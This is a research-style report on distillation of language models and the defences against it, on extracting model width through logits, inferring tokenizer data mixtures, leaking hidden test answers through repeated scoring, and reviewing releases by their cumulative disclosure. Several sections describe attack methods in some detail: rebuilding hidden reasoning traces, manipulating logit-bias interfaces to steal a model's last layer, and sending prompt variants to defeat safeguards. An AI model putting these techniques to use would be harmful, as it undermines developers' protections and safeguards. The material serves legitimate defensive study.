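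The same approach worked on commercial models. Javaheri and colleagues also had full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini for comparison, and student models reached similar levels whether or not they had learned from the full traces. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6, so they could only infer that the result would hold there. They disclosed the results to all three companies before publication.

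This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding that students still did better with exact traces after some reinforcement learning, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. OpenAI's students had only a little reinforcement learning, and O'Shei doesn't mention any attempt to rebuild full traces from the summaries. OpenAI also tested programming and security work, where a task may take many steps, while Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, on students with at most 3 billion weights. Their finding is good evidence that a defence can look strong because the test ended too soon, but weaker evidence that hiding traces would fail to slow a large company copying a leading model.

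In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) studied longer tasks. They trained students on a teacher's visible actions, such as its commands, and left the reasoning blank. In further trials they added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. A second loss kept each student close to its original behaviour, so that it could still reason in its own way when using the new skills. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, where a model carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps.

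| Teacher | Student | Test | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 12% | 25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 7% | – | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | – | 28% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is a commercial OpenAI model that hides its reasoning, and those trials used the summaries that OpenAI supplies to any customer. The student went from fixing 3% of the faults to fixing 28%, though it is still no substitute for a leading model. The first row also suggests that the summaries, which developers offer as the safe alternative, contributed more to the gain than the actions did.

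### Judging requests in batches

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence will probably fail if it leaves enough information to rebuild an approximate trace. A developer could remove more information, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone copying the model to train another to write proofs. Leaving out steps harms both of them, and the mathematician may switch to another provider.

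Developers make an exception for narrow subjects in which few customers would miss the answers. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions, and they reportedly prevented a rival from using its answers to improve his own model's abilities in that field. Refusing a whole subject works like the keystone principle on a larger scale, protecting the ability because the copier can't get any of the pieces. But a developer can't refuse all programming or mathematics questions and stay in business.

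For everything else, Javaheri and colleagues recommend defences that judge requests in batches. A developer can't tell the mathematician from the copier by one request, but may be able to from thousands of related ones. This approach fits a mosaic of quantity, since the harm lies in the total. Such defences could also catch a rival who uses a model only to grade answers, or an attacker who sends many slightly different prompts to find one that defeats a model's safeguards.

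Stopping a copying campaign in time is hard. Based on what companies had published, Javaheri and colleagues thought that developers detected campaigns only in hindsight and had not yet stopped them in progress. That may already be too pessimistic. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and Xu reports that Anthropic has since banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. But the July campaign on OpenAI's models ran for about four weeks and grew from a small number of suspicious users to 15,000. Developers also see only their own customers. If a copier buys a third of his answers from each of three companies, each company sees a smaller pattern, which is a good reason for them to share what they find.

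*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies another approach, in which the developer rewrites traces to make them less useful for training and to leave an identifying mark in any student model. Outsiders could check for the mark when one company accuses another of copying, though it can't prevent the copying. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that such marks are robust, because rephrasing the text often removes them.

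### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival gained from them. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was "far from the only factor" in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before entrenching new restrictions.

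Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes sanctions on all three companies that Anthropic accused, but grants that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign adds to a model. The gain probably depends on which ability the copier wants, how the copier's model is designed, and how well the copier can use the data. The article also describes other help that Chinese developers have had, and cites a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled chips.

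A rough calculation supports the doubters. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, the total would be 16 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions. The three companies must have built most of their models' abilities in some other way, because a model needs to be fairly capable before it can learn from a stronger model's answers. But well-chosen answers can teach a model far more per word than ordinary text, since they show it how to do the work its makers want to sell. MiniMax presumably thought so, since it collected 13 million exchanges.

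The timing of Chinese models doesn't settle the matter either. According to Just Security, they have trailed American models by about seven months on average since 2023. Distillation would cause a delay, because nobody can copy a model's answers before it is available, but so would engineers reading about a new method and repeating it. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Only the accused companies have the data to do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

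On 9 September China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as lacking any factual or legal basis, and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reports. The technique is widely used. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions, and notes that OpenAI sells tools that let businesses distil its models. But the American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's point about the technique doesn't address.

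Critics in the United States have accused the developers of hypocrisy for training their own models on text from websites and books without asking the owners. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said that Anthropic was itself guilty of stealing training data on a massive scale. An article in Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government's interest in keeping advanced abilities from China's military doesn't depend on whether those developers behaved well. This is a reasonable defence of government action, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint against the companies. The article also leaves open whether outputs that a rival has systematically extracted can legally count as trade secrets. A developer claiming that they can would have to explain how a collection can be secret when the developer sold every item in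 it to the person who compiled it.

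## What scores, logs and published figures reveal about training

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not the method its developer used to train it. Outsiders try to work out that method from what developers publish, including figures for regulators, test results and software that customers need.

### Two figures and a rule of thumb

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that training a model took 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and one of its engineers mentions at a conference that the model read 15 trillion tokens. Neither figure gives the model's size. The number of operations fits 100 billion weights and 83 trillion tokens as well as it fits a trillion weights and 8.3 trillion tokens. Together, though, the two figures determine the size through a rule that researchers commonly use:

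C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (its active parameters), and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. For each weight, predicting a token takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Dividing 5 × 10^25 by 6 × 15 trillion gives about 556 billion active parameters. The textbook formula lets a reader combine the regulator's file with the engineer's remark, just as the makers' catalogues let a reader combine the machine hall's papers.

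The result is only an estimate. If the developer rounded the operations to one digit and the tokens to the nearest trillion, the true size could be anywhere from about 484 to 632 billion. If 15 trillion is the number of distinct tokens and the model was trained on all of them twice, the size is 278 billion. The rule also gives only the number of weights used for each token, so a model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time would have about 4.4 trillion in all.

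Reinforcement learning adds another error, because its operations are separate from those spent on the 15 trillion tokens. If it took 40% of the total, the estimated size falls to 333 billion. This hardly mattered at first. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much computing as the pretraining of GPT-4o. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.) But reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, so an outsider can no longer ignore it.

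*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a looser relation, in which training loss falls predictably as the model, its data and its computing grow. An outsider with a developer's own curve could use a published loss to estimate how much computing the training took. But the curve depends on the developer's data and methods, which the outsider is trying to find out.

Most published figures come without any such formula. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argued from this that coding agents had plausibly made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. METR's *Notes* summarises the argument, which needs standard economic assumptions to turn the increase in code into an estimate of productivity, because the reported figure measures only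 how much code was merged.

### Output probabilities and a model's width

A model's width, or hidden dimension, is the number of values in its internal state just before it produces a token. Its last layer turns those few thousand values into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 tokens. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and an outsider who collects enough scores can work out the width.

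A model with a width of 2 and only three tokens might have a last layer that gives them the scores a, b and a + b. If one response has the scores 1, 2 and 3 and another has 4, 1 and 5, every later response will be a mixture of those two. For example, 6, 5 and 11 is twice the first plus the second. The width is the number of responses needed before every new one is a mixture of the earlier ones.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on commercial models after testing it on six models with public weights. For five of the six, the result was off by at most 1. Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048. With fewer responses than that, the method showed only that the width was at least as large as the number of responses, but slightly more than 2,048 responses gave the exact figure. The last few responses were no different from the rest,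 so an official judging each one separately would have had no reason to stop releasing them at that point.

OpenAI's commercial interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could raise different tokens into the visible group with each request and so recover the full list of probabilities. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Many versions of a last layer produce the same outputs, so the researchers could recover each layer only up to a mathematical transformation. For under $200, they found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

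They withheld that width at OpenAI's request. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the same model in the same year. An ordinary language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, so a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which is typical for that width, would have about 6.4 billion weights. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have several times as many.

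After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack impossible or more expensive. Hiding the probabilities only partly prevents it, because the paper also covers attacks on interfaces that let customers adjust scores but show no probabilities. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the method one layer deeper. If that layer passes information through a narrower channel, the original method overestimates how many independent values the model uses, and a finer measurement of the same responses can recover the smaller number. These results all concern a model's design and don't reveal what the developer trained it on.

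### What a tokenizer shows about the training data

Developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, and Hayase, Liu and colleagues realised in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that this order reveals what kinds of text were in the sample.

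The pair chosen at each merge must have been at least as common in the sample as every other pair at that step, so the order of the merges limits how much of the sample could have been code. Suppose the pair "th" occurs 30 times in every thousand characters of English and never in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the semicolon pair comes first in the list, code must make up at least 60% of the sample. Suppose also that "er" occurs 18 times in English and 10 times in code, and that it comes before "()", which occurs 16 times in code and never in English. Then code makes up at most 75%. A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives many such inequalities.

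Hayase and colleagues collected the inequalities from their own sample texts and used software to find the mixture that came closest to satisfying them all. They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the best alternative method. With five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, the error rose to about 1.3 points.

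"Data Mixture Inference Attack: BPE Tokenizers Reveal Training Data Compositions" estimates that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that the text for Claude's was also mostly code. It estimates that the text for GPT-4o's was 39% non-English, with at least 68 languages each making up 0.1% or more. The paper also reports that the first 100,000 merges in the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model, were copied from GPT-3.5's. This shows where part of the tokenizer came from, but does not establish that the model itself descended from GPT-3.5.

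The estimates are consistent with what developers had disclosed, but the developers haven't confirmed the new percentages. The sample used to train the tokenizer may also differ from the data used to train the model, though Hayase and colleagues write that the sample should ideally be representative of that data. They add that a tokenizer may reveal a developer's plans, since developers often design one with future models in mind.

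Even a correct mixture leaves out much of what makes training data valuable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The data improved through broader collection and better extraction and filtering of text. A list of merges reveals the share of code, but little about which code the developer threw away. (Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of what a leading model might take, so the ratio may be different at full scale.)

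### How scores leak the answers to a test

Repeated scores can expose the answers a test's owner keeps hidden. If a website reports exactly how many of 10,000 yes-or-no questions an entry got right, a contestant can change one answer, submit again and see whether the total goes up or down. The same kind of subtraction exposed Dodd's salary. Repeating it for each question would reveal every answer in about 10,000 entries.

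In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a much faster way to gain an unfair advantage. The contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the entries that score above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. A random entry gets 5,000 answers right, give or take about 50, so an entry above half is usually only slightly better than chance, but the slight advantages add up. Of 800 random entries, about 400 will score above half, and their majority vote will get about 56% of the answers right, even though the contestant has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

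Rounding the score to a whole percentage slows the attack without stopping it, because about one random entry in six will still round to 51% or more. Blum and Hardt proposed the ladder, a method that reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of one point, a contestant at 50% has about one chance in 44 of advancing with a random entry. After that she needs 52%, and the chance falls to about one in 30,000. The method also hides half-point improvements from honest contestants. For it to work, the organiser has to know which entries come from the same contestant, which is difficult if people can open accounts freely.

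### What scores suggest about size, effort and timing

Since at least 2021, people have tried to infer the size of closed models by comparing their scores on many tests with those of published models. In a similar exercise, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared the length of the tasks that models could complete with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute could complete tasks about five times as long. That relation could be used in reverse to estimate a model's training compute from the length of the tasks it can complete, but the compute estimates behind it were partly guesses for closed models.

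The relation also breaks down when developers find other ways to improve a model. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how OpenAI's losses compare with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one number:

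| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the strongest pretraining, but somebody who had only the scores would probably guess that o3 did. The losses alone wouldn't distinguish o3 from GPT-4o. Together, the scores and losses show that o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o came from something after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning. This is a fairly important mosaic effect, because rivals can learn from it which stage of training is worth their money. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. From 3.5 to 3.7, the score rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

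Outsiders have also tried to date changes in training from scores alone. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 a year for other models. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, splits the index by developer and shows that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The entry suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, although others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research.

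That guess is reasonable, but the Sonnet scores complicate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and its gain at a constant loss suggests that Anthropic was already getting a lot from later training. The scores don't show whether Anthropic used a small amount of reinforcement learning that worked well or a large amount that worked less well.

Withholding a model's name doesn't always stop readers from working out what it might be. METR published a graph of Anthropic's models in which some unreleased ones were labelled only by number. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, a reader noticed that two of the numbered models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them. The reader concluded that the models in each pair shared the same pretraining, and inferred from a third model's timing and high score that it belonged to Anthropic's larger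 Mythos series. Anthropic could easily confirm or deny this, but it has no reason to.

### What the logs add

If a developer publishes the evaluation log of an AI agent that fixes software bugs, a competitor doesn't have to infer the system prompt, the list of tools or the exact format for using each tool, because it can copy them from the log.

Comparing many runs reveals the scaffolding, the program that surrounds the model and decides what it sees and when it may act. If no run lasts longer than 50 steps, the program probably enforces a limit. If a summary replaces old results in the prompt after the thirtieth step, the program is compressing the agent's memory. A single run does not prove either rule. Behavior the model learned in training is harder to distinguish in a log from behavior that depends on instructions in the prompt. To separate the two, a competitor would have to change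 the prompt and run the model again.

Item-by-item results can also hint at a model's origins, which overall scores don't show. Suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both fail about 40 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 13. If they chose the same wrong option on 150, their mistakes are related. The models might share an ancestor or training data, or one might have learned from the other's outputs. Hard questions with one tempting wrong answer also produce matches between unrelated models, so the comparison needs several models of known origin as a baseline.

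Logs can also serve as training data. Kopiczko and colleagues found that student models improved by learning from a teacher's visible actions, which logs record. Logs often also show which runs succeeded, so a copier doesn't have to check them. The main limit is quantity. A test with 500 tasks and 20 attempts at each gives 10,000 runs, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the largest copying campaigns, though each run may be long. If a log includes the tasks and their solutions and a later model trains on it, that model's score on the same test will mean much less.

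The log may also contain secrets of the people who used the agent. *Notes* describes how METR's Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of her colleagues' work with Claude Code, a programming agent, to estimate an upper limit on how much time it saved them. An outsider with the same transcripts could have studied what METR was working on.

Keeping logs private also prevents readers from finding problems that a score doesn't show. For example, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test.

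### A check on outsiders: the pace of progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss (also expressed as perplexity) of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. OpenAI had considered what rivals could learn from the release. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

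METR drew a conclusion from the record within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. No single model's loss could have shown this change. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

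The cause is much harder to establish. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The user relies on public remarks, including one by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. This would explain a sudden drop in loss without any lasting change in the pace of research. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and a problem specific to OpenAI wouldn't explain that.

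Part of the change could come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample is small. The capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR show no matching break in 2026. METR suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Using them better would raise test scores without changing the loss.

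Rivals can be fairly sure that OpenAI's measured loss began to fall faster in early 2026. They can also see that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. They can't tell from the record what OpenAI did differently afterwards.

### A second check: how much computing Claude took

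On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had usually been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

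Willison (2025) records an earlier correction of this kind. In March 2025, Anthropic told an article's author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

A typical outside estimate starts from electricity. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* assumed that a developer could use 300 megawatts of chips for one training run, which would provide about 4 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% efficiency, three months of that comes to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The commenter therefore considered roughly 10^27 operations a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud. The multiplication is correct, but the developer may have used fewer chips or trained for less time. The estimate also depends on the number format, because these chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with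 16-bit ones. Estimates like this tend towards the most computation a developer could have used, which may be why Anthropic found them too high.

Anthropic's statement doesn't refute that estimate, since it covers "most" models and Mythos may be an exception. But it does undermine an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the hardware behind AI models. He had guessed that versions of Claude Opus 4 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and had 650 billion active parameters. He assumed 120 training tokens for each parameter, so D is 120N and the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 720N², which his two guesses satisfy.

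Nesov revised these figures in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread about Anthropic's disclosure. Cutting the operations to a quarter would by itself halve the model to about 325 billion parameters. But a model that small would be cheap to run, which didn't fit what he believed about Anthropic's prices and profit margins. He therefore also assumed that the chips ran less efficiently, that Anthropic had trained with 16-bit numbers, and that it had used only 60 tokens per parameter. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters, or about 7 × 10^25 operations.

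Even a vague correction can help a rival. Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its models, but Nesov combined it with prices to estimate a new size for one of them. His estimate proves little, because he changed three assumptions to fit one new fact, and other combinations of assumptions would have fitted it equally well. His old estimate had also been consistent with everything he knew before the correction.

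### Which training secrets outsiders can recover

Outsiders' best-supported inference is a model's width, because Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI to confirm that their method was effective. The next best supported is the mixture of text behind a tokenizer. The method for inferring it recovered known mixtures very accurately, but developers haven't confirmed the figures for their own tokenizers. Outsiders can calculate a model's active size from its training operations and tokens if both figures are right and cover the same stage of training. If they have both a model's loss and its scores, they can also tell whether it improved during or after pretraining. Kaplan, an insider, supports this inference by reporting that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models while barely changing their loss.

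Outsiders can still only guess how much computing went into a particular closed model, and Anthropic's corrections suggest that their guesses have tended to be too high. They can also only guess which unreleased models share a pretraining run, when each developer began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026. None of these methods recovers a training recipe, such as the filters a developer applied to its data or the tasks it chose for reinforcement learning. The methods can narrow a model's width or token count to one value or a small range, but a great many recipes could produce the same scores.

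## How to review releases by their cumulative effect

A company or agency that publishes regularly can judge each proposed release together with everything it has already released. In a 2013 memorandum, OMB asked agencies to do something similar, but set no limit on the public sources they had to consider. The work is manageable if the people who approve releases (the release desk) start from a short list of secrets and look only for facts that relate to them.

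### The steps

The desk first names each secret as narrowly as it can. "The share of training computation that went to reinforcement learning" is narrow enough to check, but "our training methods" is too broad because almost any fact about a model bears on them. For each secret, the desk also records how close an outsider may come to working it out and when it will stop mattering. The US rule on compilations has no such measure.

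Engineers then list the ways an expert could work out the secret and the facts needed for each. They can start with methods that outsiders have published, such as the rule C = 6ND, which gives a model's pretraining computation from its active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on.

The desk also records which of those facts are already public, including those in customer documentation, conference talks, job adverts and partners' publications. It is better to enter each fact with its precision and date, such as "20 trillion tokens, system card, March", than to link to a 200-page system card. A fact stays in the record even if the company later deletes the page. Because the record sorts clues by the secret they lead to, it needs as much protection as the secrets do.

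When somebody proposes a release, the desk adds the facts in it to the record and works through every inference again. It should also add anything the company has already promised to publish, since two items that are each safe alone may not be safe once both are public.

This catches only the inferences that the engineers thought of. The desk should therefore ask people who don't know the secret, or a model that has never seen the company's internal documents, to work out the secret from the public record, once without the new item and once with it. They should give their answer as a range and say how sure they are. If they succeed only with the new item, the desk has good reason to withhold that item. If they fail both times, that is weaker evidence for releasing it, because a rival has more time and its own unpublished experiments, and next year's model may succeed.

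The desk can then release the item, release it with less detail, delay it until the secret has lost its value, or refuse. Whoever wants the item published should take part in the decision, because otherwise the desk will hear about every leak but not about research that couldn't be done because information was withheld.

### Five releases by one developer

Suppose a developer spent 40% of a model's training computation on reinforcement learning and the rest on pretraining. It keeps this split secret because knowing it would show rivals where to invest. The desk will accept outsiders estimating the reinforcement learning share as long as their range is at least 50 percentage points wide. Over a year, five items come up for release.

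| Release | Relevant fact | Share an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark table | Scores on 12 tests | 0–100% |
| System card | 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text | 0–100% |
| An outside evaluator's logs | Timestamps that suggest 50 to 200 billion active parameters | 0–100% |
| Research paper | Exactly 100 billion active parameters | 0–100% |
| Energy figure | 20 gigawatt-hours for all of the model's training | 25–50% |

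Once the paper is published, anyone can calculate that pretraining took 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This doesn't reveal the share spent on reinforcement learning, because nobody outside knows the total. But suppose the chips' public specifications imply about 10^24 operations per gigawatt-hour, within a fifth either way. An energy figure of 20 gigawatt-hours then implies a total of 1.6 to 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Pretraining accounts for 50% to 75% of that, leaving 25% to 50% for reinforcement learning. That range is only 25 points wide, so adding the energy figure reveals too much. A reviewer who looked at the energy figure alone would probably have approved it at once, since electricity use seems about the least technical thing a developer can publish.

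The desk can approve a range instead of refusing. If the company says that training used between 10 and 30 gigawatt-hours, the share could be anything from 0 to 67%, but the public still learns roughly how much electricity the model took.

The energy figure is damaging only because it comes last. If the paper had left out the model's size, outsiders would have had only the rough estimate from the timestamps, and even the exact energy figure would have left the share anywhere between 0 and 75%. Following the keystone principle, a desk that knew an energy figure was due could have asked the paper's authors to omit the model's size, which most readers didn't need. The desk would have had to ask before publication, because rivals have downloaded the paper by the time the fifth item arrives.

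The benchmark table adds nothing to this calculation, but the desk should still record it. If the company later publishes its pretraining loss, readers could combine the loss with the scores to see which stage of training improved the model.

### Why checking can be hard

The invented case takes one line of arithmetic, but in general it is much harder to check whether a set of answers determines a secret. In *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) considered databases that hold a 1 or a 0 for each person and answer questions about totals. If two people have a total of 2, both must have a 1. A checking method made for ordinary numbers, such as salaries, misses this because it also allows values such as 0.5 and 1.5.

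A checker can show that one person's value is still hidden by finding two lists of 1s and 0s that fit all the answers but differ on that person. To prove that the answers reveal the value, the checker must rule out every list that gives that person the other value, and 100 people have about 10^30 possible lists. The problem is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for questions about ranges on a single scale, such as age, and a cautious approximate method. Jonsson and Krokhin, in *Computational complexity of auditing finite attributes in statistical databases*, later identified the classes of question that a computer can check quickly and proved that the problem is coNP-complete for all the others.

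These results describe the worst case, and software still solved most blocks in the 2010 census tables. A developer's review desk has far fewer facts to combine, and an inference nobody listed is probably a bigger danger than one that takes too long to check.

Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose a developer has privately tested three unreleased models, A, B and C, and a journalist asks for the highest score. The developer says it is 90. The journalist then asks for the higher score of A and B. If that is also 90, the developer answers, because the answer doesn't reveal which of the two scored 90. If it is lower, the developer refuses, because the answer would reveal that C scored 90. But a journalist who understands this policy can infer C's score from the refusal.

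Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor decide whether to answer a new question without looking at its true answer. He uses only the question itself and the earlier questions and answers. In the example, some possible answers would expose C, so he always refuses, even when the true answer would be harmless. The journalist could have predicted the refusal herself, so she learns nothing from it. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later method with the same aim that handles sums, maxima and other kinds of question together.

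The desk in the invented case broke this rule because it looked at the true energy figure before deciding. If the company usually publishes exact figures and gives a range only when the exact figure is revealing, readers can infer from a range that the exact figure is revealing. The company would do better to set a policy without looking at the figure, such as giving only a range for any model whose size and token count are both public. An agency that refuses to say whether it has records needs the same consistency.

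A release desk's decisions can themselves reveal protected information. *AuditLock* (2026), which describes a check on synthetic datasets before publication, proves that someone who can rerun such an audit without limit, choosing the statistic each time, can reconstruct the underlying private records. A partner who can resubmit a draft to a release desk until it passes has a similar opportunity, so the desk should limit the number of attempts.

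### Budgets, rate limits and batches

A public release reaches everyone, so the desk needs only one record of what it has released. Answers to individual requesters are harder to control. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), the main problems with restricting database queries are the computing needed to track earlier queries and the ability of users to collude. One person with many accounts can combine answers in the same way.

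A fixed budget deals with this if it covers everybody. Suppose a developer scores outsiders' entries on a private test and reports whole percentages, so each score carries at most 6.66 bits. With a total budget of 1,000 bits, it can report 150 scores, however many accounts ask for them. The guarantee is firm, but it wastes most of the budget on bits that have nothing to do with the hidden answers, and one contestant can use up everybody's share. A developer also can't calculate how many bits of a training recipe a research paper contains. Budgets therefore suit long series of similar, measurable releases, and a desk that handles papers and system cards will have to settle for a tolerance for each secret.

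Rate limits mostly force someone copying a model to spend more time or use more accounts. If each account can send 1,000 requests a day, collecting 16 million answers takes 160 days with 100 accounts, or ten days with 1,600. A 160-day delay is useful when the secret will be out of date in six months.

Batch-level detection is the only one of these measures that directly targets split identities, but it can't take back the answers a copier received before being noticed. It makes sense for a developer to use all three, with a strict budget for the few things it can count.

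### What developers must publish

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. With each new such model, they must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a framework describing how they manage these risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The public can't request the summaries sent to the state.

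The law doesn't require anyone to publish a model's size, training data, energy use or logs, so in the invented case it wouldn't have forced out any of the facts that revealed the share. But if a developer publishes a report expressly because the law requires it, rivals do learn one small fact, that the model took more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't cross that threshold. A developer can avoid revealing this by publishing the same report for every model.

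A developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe the nature of each redaction and give the reason for it. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has almost the same redaction clause as California's law. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which California's law doesn't specify. An earlier bill would have given the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request, but the final redaction clause only requires the developer to keep it. The state can still seek information in other ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services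 will administer the Act, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the department can write regulations and require further information in developers' disclosure statements.

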